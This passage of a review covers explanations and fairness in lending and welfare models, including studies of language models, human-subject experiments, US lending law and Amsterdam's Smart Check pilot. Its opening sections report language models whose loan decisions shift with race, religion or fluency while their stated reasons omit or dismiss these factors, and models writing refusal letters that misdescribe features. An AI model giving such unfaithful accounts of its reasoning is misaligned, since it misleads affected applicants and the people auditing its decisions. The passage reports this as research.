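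The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every unverbalized gender bias favoured women, and every unverbalized racial bias favoured minority applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where it changed the decision. In one pair, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version but as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two Gemma models also favoured loan applicants with fluent English or a formal tone. Fluency can be a proxy for national origin, so checking the reasons only for mentions of race or religion could miss its influence.

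The 30% threshold is generous. If a model cites religion in 40% of the decisions that religion changed, the study doesn't count the bias as unverbalized, although most of the affected applicants would never learn of it. The study also counts a detail as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. If such a detail did change the decision, calling it irrelevant would mislead an applicant more than not mentioning it.

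Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to reduce its unverbalized biases. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B had as many of these biases as a related model without such training.

### Language models that explain another model's decisions

A lender could keep its ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to turn SHAP values into a letter explaining the decision. For credit, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) favours this approach over having the language model identify the important features itself. The letter can then be checked against the SHAP values, but it can still be wrong more often for one group than for another.

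In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters to 100 people with an unfavourable prediction in each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The models that made these predictions did not use the protected attributes. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a feature had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini.

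The smaller models' errors often sounded plausible. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always improved a person's prediction, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the model correctly identified whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Changing the protected attribute in the prompt hardly affected such errors, because they came from the other features.

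Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem in letters about law-school admission. It added a statement that race and gender had played no role to 38% of non-white applicants' letters, but to only 12% of white applicants' letters. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. These statements took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

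In a related experiment, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) fixed the decision in the prompt and changed only details such as the person's name. The explanations differed in length, tone and other respects, but the statistical test checked only whether the absolute differences were above zero, and ordinary variation in wording would be enough to produce that result. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect.

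None of these experiments used a scoring model with a fairness constraint, and such a constraint could make plausible errors more common. The lender that reached parity by counting long residence against applicants used a weight that contradicts common sense. A language model writing the refusal letter could follow the common-sense assumption and describe long residence as a strength, even when it was the main reason for the refusal.

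## Studies of people who read the explanations

A loan officer may use a model's explanation to judge whether the model is fair and whether to follow its recommendation. Many researchers expect explanations to help with both. Several experiments have tested this by giving people recommendations from biased models, with and without explanations.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles published since 2016 and sorted their claims into seven kinds. According to these articles, explanations make systems fairer in some general sense; help people measure unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it; inform judgments of fairness; make systems seem fairer; or let people apply their own ideas of fairness.

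Deck and colleagues consider the general claim misleading. Approval rates alone can establish demographic parity, and people can still object to a system they understand completely. The claim about measurement is also weakly supported where articles assume that a low attribution for Z guarantees parity, because Begley and colleagues' census model is a counterexample to that assumption.

Methods such as Begley and colleagues' give better support to the claim about tracing sources, although the answer depends on the definition of fairness. Attempts to reduce unfairness often remove the influence of Z, which can backfire when a feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. For example, students who can afford training and retakes may get higher test scores, so the same score may predict different college results for richer and poorer groups, and a model without Z can't adjust for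 that difference.

The evidence is mixed on the last three claims, which concern people's reactions. In experiments the survey cites, some kinds of explanation helped people recognize unfairness, but the effect depended on the context.

### Same recommendations, different highlights

Schöffer's thesis, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), reports an online study in which people viewed an automated system more favourably when they received more information about it, other things being equal. Schöffer warns that designers could exploit this to win trust for a bad system.

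The thesis also includes an experiment on what the information contains. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) describes it in more detail. The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation. The other two saw the model's most influential words highlighted by LIME. In one group these words were relevant to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and in the other they were associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

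The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so all participants got the same recommendations. Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct. The six errors all followed stereotypes, as the models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were relevant to the task and 2.54 when they were gendered. Both models treated these men and women identically, so the higher rating was not a sign of more balanced outcomes. The ratings weren't necessarily mistaken, because the questions were about the model's procedures, and one asked directly whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words.

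In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of the study, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered highlights overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw task-relevant ones. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the model as unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

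Neither kind of highlight helped people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with task-relevant highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. Following every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1%.

The highlights did affect the gap in error rates between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. This gap of about 19 points fell to 9.7 with gendered highlights and grew with task-relevant ones. The gap in how often participants mistook teachers for professors changed in the same directions.

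Overriding the model more often would have narrowed these gaps even if people had done it at random. The model mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points. If someone had randomly overridden 30% of recommendations, the expected gap would have been 30 points, and at 40% it would have been 15. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise attribute the narrower gap to a shift in errors rather than better judgment. Gendered highlights seem to have led people to label more women as professors, whether or not they were, though these differences were at most marginally significant.

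### Gender and a proxy for gender

Words like "husband" make a model's use of gender obvious. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also notice bias that works through a proxy. Their 350 US participants, also from Prolific, predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added each applicant's gender and university, making women less likely to have repaid in the data. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the university, which could be a women's college.

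Each participant judged ten applicants, received a disclosure about the model, and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so women's acceptance rate was 67% of men's. The explanations were bar charts showing how strongly each feature counted for or against the applicant.

The disclosure said that the model had failed the 80% rule, a US guideline that treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Some participants who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning about proxies.

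The table shows estimated changes in participants' five-point ratings of how fair the model was to both genders, and in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in the participants' own decisions. A ratio of 1 is demographic parity.

| Feature shown | What changed | Fairness rating | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanations added | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| University | Explanations added | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
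| University | Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| University | Bias and link to gender disclosed, with explanations | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| University | Bias and link to gender disclosed, without explanations | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| University | Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none of them | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Explanations helped people notice bias that came directly from gender, but not bias through the university. In both cases, the explanations made people's decisions less equal. The acceptance rate for women fell by 13 points when the charts included gender and by 7 when they included the university, while the rate for men did not change significantly. Some participants came to judge the colleges in line with the model's predictions. One justified a prediction about a graduate of a women's college by writing that she "didn't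 go to a good college".

Disclosing the link between college and gender clearly helped people recognize the bias. Among those who saw explanations, the share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 22 percentage points when they learned of the link and by 3 when they learned only that the model was biased. The evidence that disclosing the link also helped them correct the bias is weaker. The acceptance ratio rose by 0.16 with the link disclosed and 0.10 without it, each with a standard error of 0.035.

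Some of the improvement may not be due to the disclosures. Every participant received some disclosure, and a questionnaire after the first ten applicants had already asked whether the model was fair to both genders. A control group that judged ten more applicants without a disclosure would show how much of the change came from practice or from thinking about gender. The disclosures mostly undid the harm done by the explanations, since people with explanations and full disclosure made barely more equal decisions than people with neither (last row of the table).

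Goyal and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair, even after they stopped seeing its advice.

These results seem to conflict with those for the biographies, where explanations that revealed the use of gender narrowed the gap. Neither experiment tested why, but two differences might explain it. Participants could read a biography and form their own opinion, but they had little basis for judging whether a stranger would repay a loan. The loan charts also listed gender beside plausible reasons such as employment, while the gendered highlights showed little besides gender.

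Women's colleges are also fairly easy to recognize as a proxy. Even so, one participant who suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. A loan officer would be much less likely to recognize time at address as a proxy.

### Charts of the model's bias

An explanation can also show people a model's bias directly, rather than leaving them to infer it from features. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people in the US decided whether to grant parole, based on profiles adapted from COMPAS. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made half the recommendations correct and generated the charts from random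 numbers.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates refused parole, then did the same for men and women. The average differences fell when participants had recommendations and fell further when they also had charts. The researchers conclude that fairness explanations reduced bias.

However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. When deciding alone, they saw only four candidates from each group, so even an unbiased person would often refuse more from one group than the other by chance. The last column of the table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for people who decide every case by tossing a coin.

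| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The different numbers of decisions could therefore explain the whole improvement. The researchers report a simulation in which the added variability was not significant, but that result is hard to reconcile with the coin-toss figures.

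In the same study, the share of refused candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% to 63%, though overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is odd, because half of the candidates had reoffended, and at 60% accuracy more than half of all refusals must have been correct. It may be low because participants who refused nobody were counted as 0%, and a participant is more likely to refuse nobody when making only eight decisions.

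The charts didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the recommendations (58.9% without charts, 56.6% with). Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They found the system harder to use with the charts. This experiment provides little evidence that showing people a model's group outcomes works, though it may still be a good idea, and Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest it.

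### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people a model's explanations from before and after applying a fairness constraint. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) compares attributions and counterfactuals before and after removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs. But the comparison is computational, and removing the attribute doesn't impose any fairness criterion.

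If people react to the lender's explanations as they did to the biographies, they may rate its unconstrained model as fairer than the one that counts long residence against applicants, because the unconstrained model's explanations cite only income. A loan officer might also override refusals that seem to rest on long residence. Most of the applicants who benefit would be in group A, so the approval gap would reopen.

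Telling people why a model gives weight to a sensitive feature could help. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's objections to using sensitive features changed when they learned that including these features could equalize error rates, or that leaving them out could hurt marginalized groups.

An experiment could give three groups of loan officers the same applicants. One group would see the unconstrained model's recommendations and explanations, the second would see the constrained model's, and the third would see the constrained model's along with the reason for the unusual weight. The experiment would measure whether officers can tell which model has the smaller approval gap, which recommendations they override, and the approval gap and error rates of their final decisions. Comparing the groups' decisions on applicants for whom the models make the same recommendation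 would isolate the effect of the explanations, as in the biography experiment. A similar experiment in hospitals could test whether clinicians distrust a model whose explanations change after a constraint is added.

Such a study should also use people who make these decisions for a living. The participants in all three experiments were recruited online and their decisions affected no real applicant. In the biography experiment, a correct answer earned them five pence. Professionals have training, rules to follow and supervisors to answer to, which could make them rely on a model either more or less. Goyal and colleagues add that their participants saw applicants one at a time, so someone who wanted to accept more women couldn't compare applicants to decide which women to accept. The biography and loan experiments used logistic regression, so they didn't test how people cope with the larger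 fidelity gaps of complex models.

All the participants also acted as decision-makers, so these experiments don't show how refused applicants would react to the same explanations.

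## Lending records on group testing and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, require a lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the specific reasons. Until July 2026, a lender could also violate Regulation B through disparate impact, which meant using a neutral rule that unjustifiably harmed a protected group. Lenders therefore had legal reasons both to test their models by group and to explain them accurately.

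### What a refusal letter must contain

A lender has to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and it can't simply tell the applicant that her score was too low. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan (the commentary's example is the age of her car). Lenders may choose how many reasons to give, though regulators consider more than four unlikely to help.

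In the earlier example, a lender refused a woman because it counted long residence against applicants to reach parity. Its letter to her has to list length of residence as a reason. But the commentary also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and uses this factor as its example. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful and accurate letter would therefore almost certainly mislead her into thinking that she hadn't lived at her address long enough.

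Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, which for a linear score gives the same differences as SHAP values. Another compares her points with those of people who scored at or just above the cut-off. The two methods can rank the reasons differently. The applicant who scored 50 against a cut-off of 53 was 10 points below the overall average on income and 6 below on debt, so the first method ranks income first. Suppose the people who just passed were 3 points below the overall average on income but 5 above it on debt. She was 7 points below them on income and 11 below on debt, so the second method ranks debt first.

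Raising the cut-off for her group could change the reasons the lender gives her under the second method, because the lender would then compare her with stronger applicants. The letter would still not mention the cut-off.

### Disparate impact before July 2026

Regulation B called its disparate-impact standard the effects test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the regulation, abolished the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which also describes how it worked. A practice could be unlawful if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate and the practice looked neutral. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a practice with a less disparate impact could reasonably have met that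 need equally well.

For example, a minimum income rule may turn away more women than men, but under the old commentary it was likely to be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship with creditworthiness. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2012), applies the same reasoning to factors that reflect discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labor market. A lender could use such a factor if it demonstrably affected risk and no less discriminatory approach would serve the same objective.

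The effects test therefore never required demographic parity. A lender with a large gap in approval rates could comply if it could justify its model and had no better alternative. It had to test the model to know whether it met those conditions.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General settled with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, over allegations about both group outcomes and the duty to give reasons. The terms are in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that takes the place of a lawsuit. Earnest paid $2.5 million but denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

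Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose based on what they expected to predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. An applicant could lose points because of how other people from her college had repaid their loans. The state alleged that using this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. The agreement gives no approval rates, so the size of the disparity is unknown.

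The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for deciding whether a variable would predict default. If so, Earnest could not have known whether using the default rate harmed any group or whether the rate was useful enough to justify the harm. Company policy required written certification that each new criterion met its fair-lending standards, but the compliance officer allegedly never received any. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, so the model would have carried over any bias in them.

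According to the allegations, Earnest employees who refused an applicant chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, such as the cohort default rate, school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked a different one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without any insight into its decision.

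Nothing in the agreement suggests that Earnest used a fairness constraint. The case is about untested models and faulty reasons, and reasons can be faulty even when the model is simple. A scorecard is among the easiest models to explain, but a correct explanation of the score doesn't help if the menu of reasons has no entry for it.

A fairness constraint could cause the same failure. A lender whose model used only income would not need to include length of residence on its menu of reasons for refusal. If it then retrained the model for parity, and the new model used length of residence, employees working from the old menu would have to give some other reason to people refused because of long residence.

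Some of Earnest's decisions also depended on factors outside the score. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, and the state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay. SHAP values for the score would not reflect the overrides or the automatic refusals, just as they do not reflect a group threshold.

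Under the agreement, Earnest must test its underwriting models every year and after events such as an update. It must also have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable and to validate each reason on every notice. Validating each reason is a stricter standard than good average fidelity, because many notices can still give wrong reasons when the average is good.

Earnest also may not use the cohort default rate or school rank again. The ban alone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, because degree type and other inputs could carry some of the same information, as marital status did when Begley and colleagues stopped their census model from using sex. The annual tests should show whether this has happened.

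### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The last step of the effects test gave lenders a reason to look for alternatives before someone else found one. A lender starts with its most accurate model and trains others by adding or removing features, changing the settings or penalizing the gap between groups. It compares the models' predictive performance and approval rates on the same applicants, then picks one that narrows the gap with little loss of performance. The old rule didn't specify how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still serve the lender's needs "as well".

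Suppose the lender that predicts profit from income considers two alternatives. One adds time at address and halves the score's covariance with group membership. The other adds the applicant's record of paying rent. Assume that this record predicts profit as strongly as income does, is independent of the other features and doesn't differ between the groups. With equally large groups, normally distributed features within each group and a cut-off of 0.5, the results are:

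| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's rate as a share of A's | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 42% | 20% | 48% | – |
| Income and time at address | 35% | 24% | 68% | +0.05 |
| Income and rent record | 44% | 28% | 64% | −1.00 |

A search based only on the ratio of approval rates would select the model that uses time at address. The rent model has nearly as good a ratio, predicts profit better and approves more people in both groups. Its refusal letters would also be more useful, because they would cite an applicant's income or rent payments, and improving either would help her. Under the time-at-address model, some applicants would have to move house to raise their scores. A lender could therefore compare the reasons too, by listing the most common principal reasons under each model and checking whether applicants would understand them.

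The example shows why a search shouldn't be limited to reweighting the features a lender already has, although better data won't always be available and a new feature could widen the gap.

The lender has to derive the reasons from the model it chooses, even if it started with a different one. This means recalculating the attributions, updating any menu of reasons and checking that a change in the stated factor would raise the score. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to mention the search. If an applicant in group A is denied under the time-at-address model, her letter explains that denial and doesn't mention that the income model would have approved her. The same would be true if the lender had switched models for any other purpose.

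### The 2026 rule

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The agency deleted the effects test from the regulation and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for one. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

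A lender must still explain a refusal accurately, because the CFPB didn't amend the section of Regulation B that contains this duty. The CFPB also rejected a commenter's claim that the rule would create new obligations for adverse action notices. But under the revised regulation, a lender no longer has to justify a neutral model's unequal outcomes.

The CFPB's main argument is that the laws on employment and housing contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable", while ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that allowed courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a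 violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answered that a committee report can't override the text and that the damages clause could refer to degrees of intent.

A 2015 Supreme Court decision is harder for the agency to explain. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, although that section, like ECOA, has no phrase about effects. The CFPB points out that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and similar characteristics. Appraisers would not need this exemption if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and ECOA has no comparable exemption. This distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its reading of that section.

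The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though one of those rulings was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them.

The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing models and evaluating alternatives, including the kind of search described above. It acknowledges that some people may be refused credit or pay more as a result, but it had no data to estimate either effect. It also expects other laws to limit any change in lenders' behavior. One commenter called this inconsistent with the predicted savings. The CFPB replied that the rule allows lenders to save money but doesn't mean they will.

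### Other laws and the court challenges

Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgages, and under federal laws on employment discrimination. Federal agencies may do little to enforce them, however. An executive order of April 2025 directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.)

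For student loans, car loans and credit cards, much now depends on the states. The CFPB refers to state laws similar to ECOA without naming them. The Massachusetts attorney general has used a general consumer-protection law, and the Earnest agreement shows how far that approach depends on ECOA. The state first alleged that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA and therefore state law. It separately alleged that using the rate discriminated by race and was itself an unfair practice. The first argument conflicts with the revised Regulation B, but the second could survive. The settlement doesn't establish whether a court would accept either argument.

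Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two nonprofits and two companies filed the first on 27 May 2026 in Washington, D.C. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which supplies statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI, which develops software. Both companies could presumably lose business if lenders stopped testing for disparate impact.

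Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports in a later article that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The publication predicts an appeal whatever the result and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The second suit was filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations. NCLC, which published the announcement, is one of the organizations representing them.

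### Whether a lender may use group membership

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach parity, but ECOA's ban on discrimination prevents US lenders from openly doing this by race or sex, whether or not the effects test applies. The commentary to Regulation B also bars lenders from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable in a scoring system. They may use age if the system is statistically sound and doesn't count old age against anyone. They may even favour elderly applicants, so the law already allows one open adjustment by group.

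Special purpose credit programs used to offer another. A for-profit lender could reserve such a program for people of a certain race or sex if, without it, they would probably get no credit or get it on worse terms. The 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex in this way. The CFPB suggests that lenders could open these programs to all socioeconomically disadvantaged borrowers instead. This would replace group membership with features correlated with it, much as a model trained for parity without Z does.

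The position of such a model is less clear. If the lender weighted time at address only to offset a gap between groups, a critic could call it a proxy designed to advantage group B. The lender could answer that it meant to remove a disparity, not to favour anyone. The CFPB's wording doesn't settle which description is right, and the agency didn't discuss constraints on training.

Lenders have a stronger case when they use group membership only to compare finished models. The model gives weight to the rent record because it predicts profit, and the lender would have reason to use that record even if it had never looked at the groups. Lenders generally can't ask about race outside mortgage lending, so they often have to estimate applicants' groups for testing. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing this. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be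 too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. A mortgage lender therefore still has to watch for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, without clear advice on how far it may go under ECOA.

The CFPB also argues on constitutional grounds that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race and so to treat similar people differently. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions. Opponents note that the Court has accepted disparate impact under several other laws. They add that credit, unlike university admission, isn't a contest for a limited number of places.

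Whether that is true depends on how a lender closes the gap. Raising group A's cut-off takes loans away from some applicants. Lowering only group B's cut-off avoids this but adds risk for the lender. A lender with a fixed amount to lend can't avoid it, because every additional loan to one group leaves less for the other. The rent model avoids the conflict by approving more people in both groups, provided the lender has the money.

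The legal risk also affects what a lender is willing to tell applicants. The woman refused because of her long residence would understand the decision much better if the letter explained that the factor offsets a difference between groups. But that explanation would be written evidence that the lender considered group membership when it chose the weight. Since Regulation B accepts "length of residence" as a reason, a cautious lender would probably give only that reason.

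## The record of Amsterdam's welfare screening model

The city of Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model that people can read, tested it for bias, adjusted it and gave journalists the code. Amsterdam was much more open than US lenders, who have legal reasons to say little about adjusting a model for fairness.

### What the model flagged

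Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The main aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any benefits they weren't entitled to.

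The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, also lists information on income and housing. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Smart Check gave each application a score from 0 to 1 and flagged those above 0.56. According to the register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

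### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature:

log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Each curve f gives the number of points for every possible value of its feature. Training builds the curves from very small decision trees that each use one feature. It cycles through the features many times, and each new tree corrects a little of the remaining error. A feature's curve is the sum of its trees. This type of model can also include terms for selected pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

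The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score, so the cut-off of 0.56 corresponds to log-odds of 0.24. Suppose the constant is −0.4 and an applicant gets +0.3 for earlier benefits, −0.2 for assets, +0.6 for having three addresses on file and nothing for the other inputs. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, and the model flags the application. If a single address is worth zero points, the same applicant with only one on file would score 0.43, and the model would not flag the application.

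These points are exact attributions. If the model has no pair terms and each curve averages zero, they equal the log-odds SHAP values computed by treating features as independent. The fidelity gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found with LIME can't arise, because the explanation doesn't use a second model to approximate the first. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem about simple rules covers neither this kind of model nor a scorecard.

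A readable score can still be misleading. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model, and its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that over half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If those shares were exactly 50% and 7%, the caseworkers' rate was right, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application needed investigation. The curves would look the same whether that score meant a 56% chance or a 9% chance.

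### Bias in the first version

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that their labels were partly subjective. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version. A "positive" is now a flag, which is bad for the applicant.

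| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose to equalize the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires checking only the people the model flags.

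Wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still leave innocent people in one group at greater risk. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly. But among applicants who were not worth investigating, it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch.

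### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. It did not try to correct any other bias.

The table shows whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly, based on Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center report.

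| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, tests | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, tests | Almost equal | Men, with little change |
| Reweighted version, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. After the city reweighted the data, the model treated the nationalities almost equally in tests, and the bias reversed direction only when the city applied it to new applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the cut-off was too low, but does not explain why the bias reversed.

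Chance may have contributed to the pilot's 22% higher rate of wrong flags for women than for men. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The published accounts don't give the group sizes behind the 22%, so its statistical significance is unclear.

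This uncertainty may explain why the city's own conclusion was more cautious. On its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive and says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. But the journalists found that the model flagged more people and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Their detailed results for eight demographic groups came from tests the city ran for them, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

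Even in the tests, reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates, as well as the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Differing base rates rule out perfect equality on every measure at once, but a better model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

The city dropped the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024, but the city's account and Lighthouse's own methodology both give November 2023.

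### What the curves could tell the city

Staff could use the curves to see how each input affected a score. For instance, they could see that the model penalized people for having several addresses and ask whether that was reasonable.

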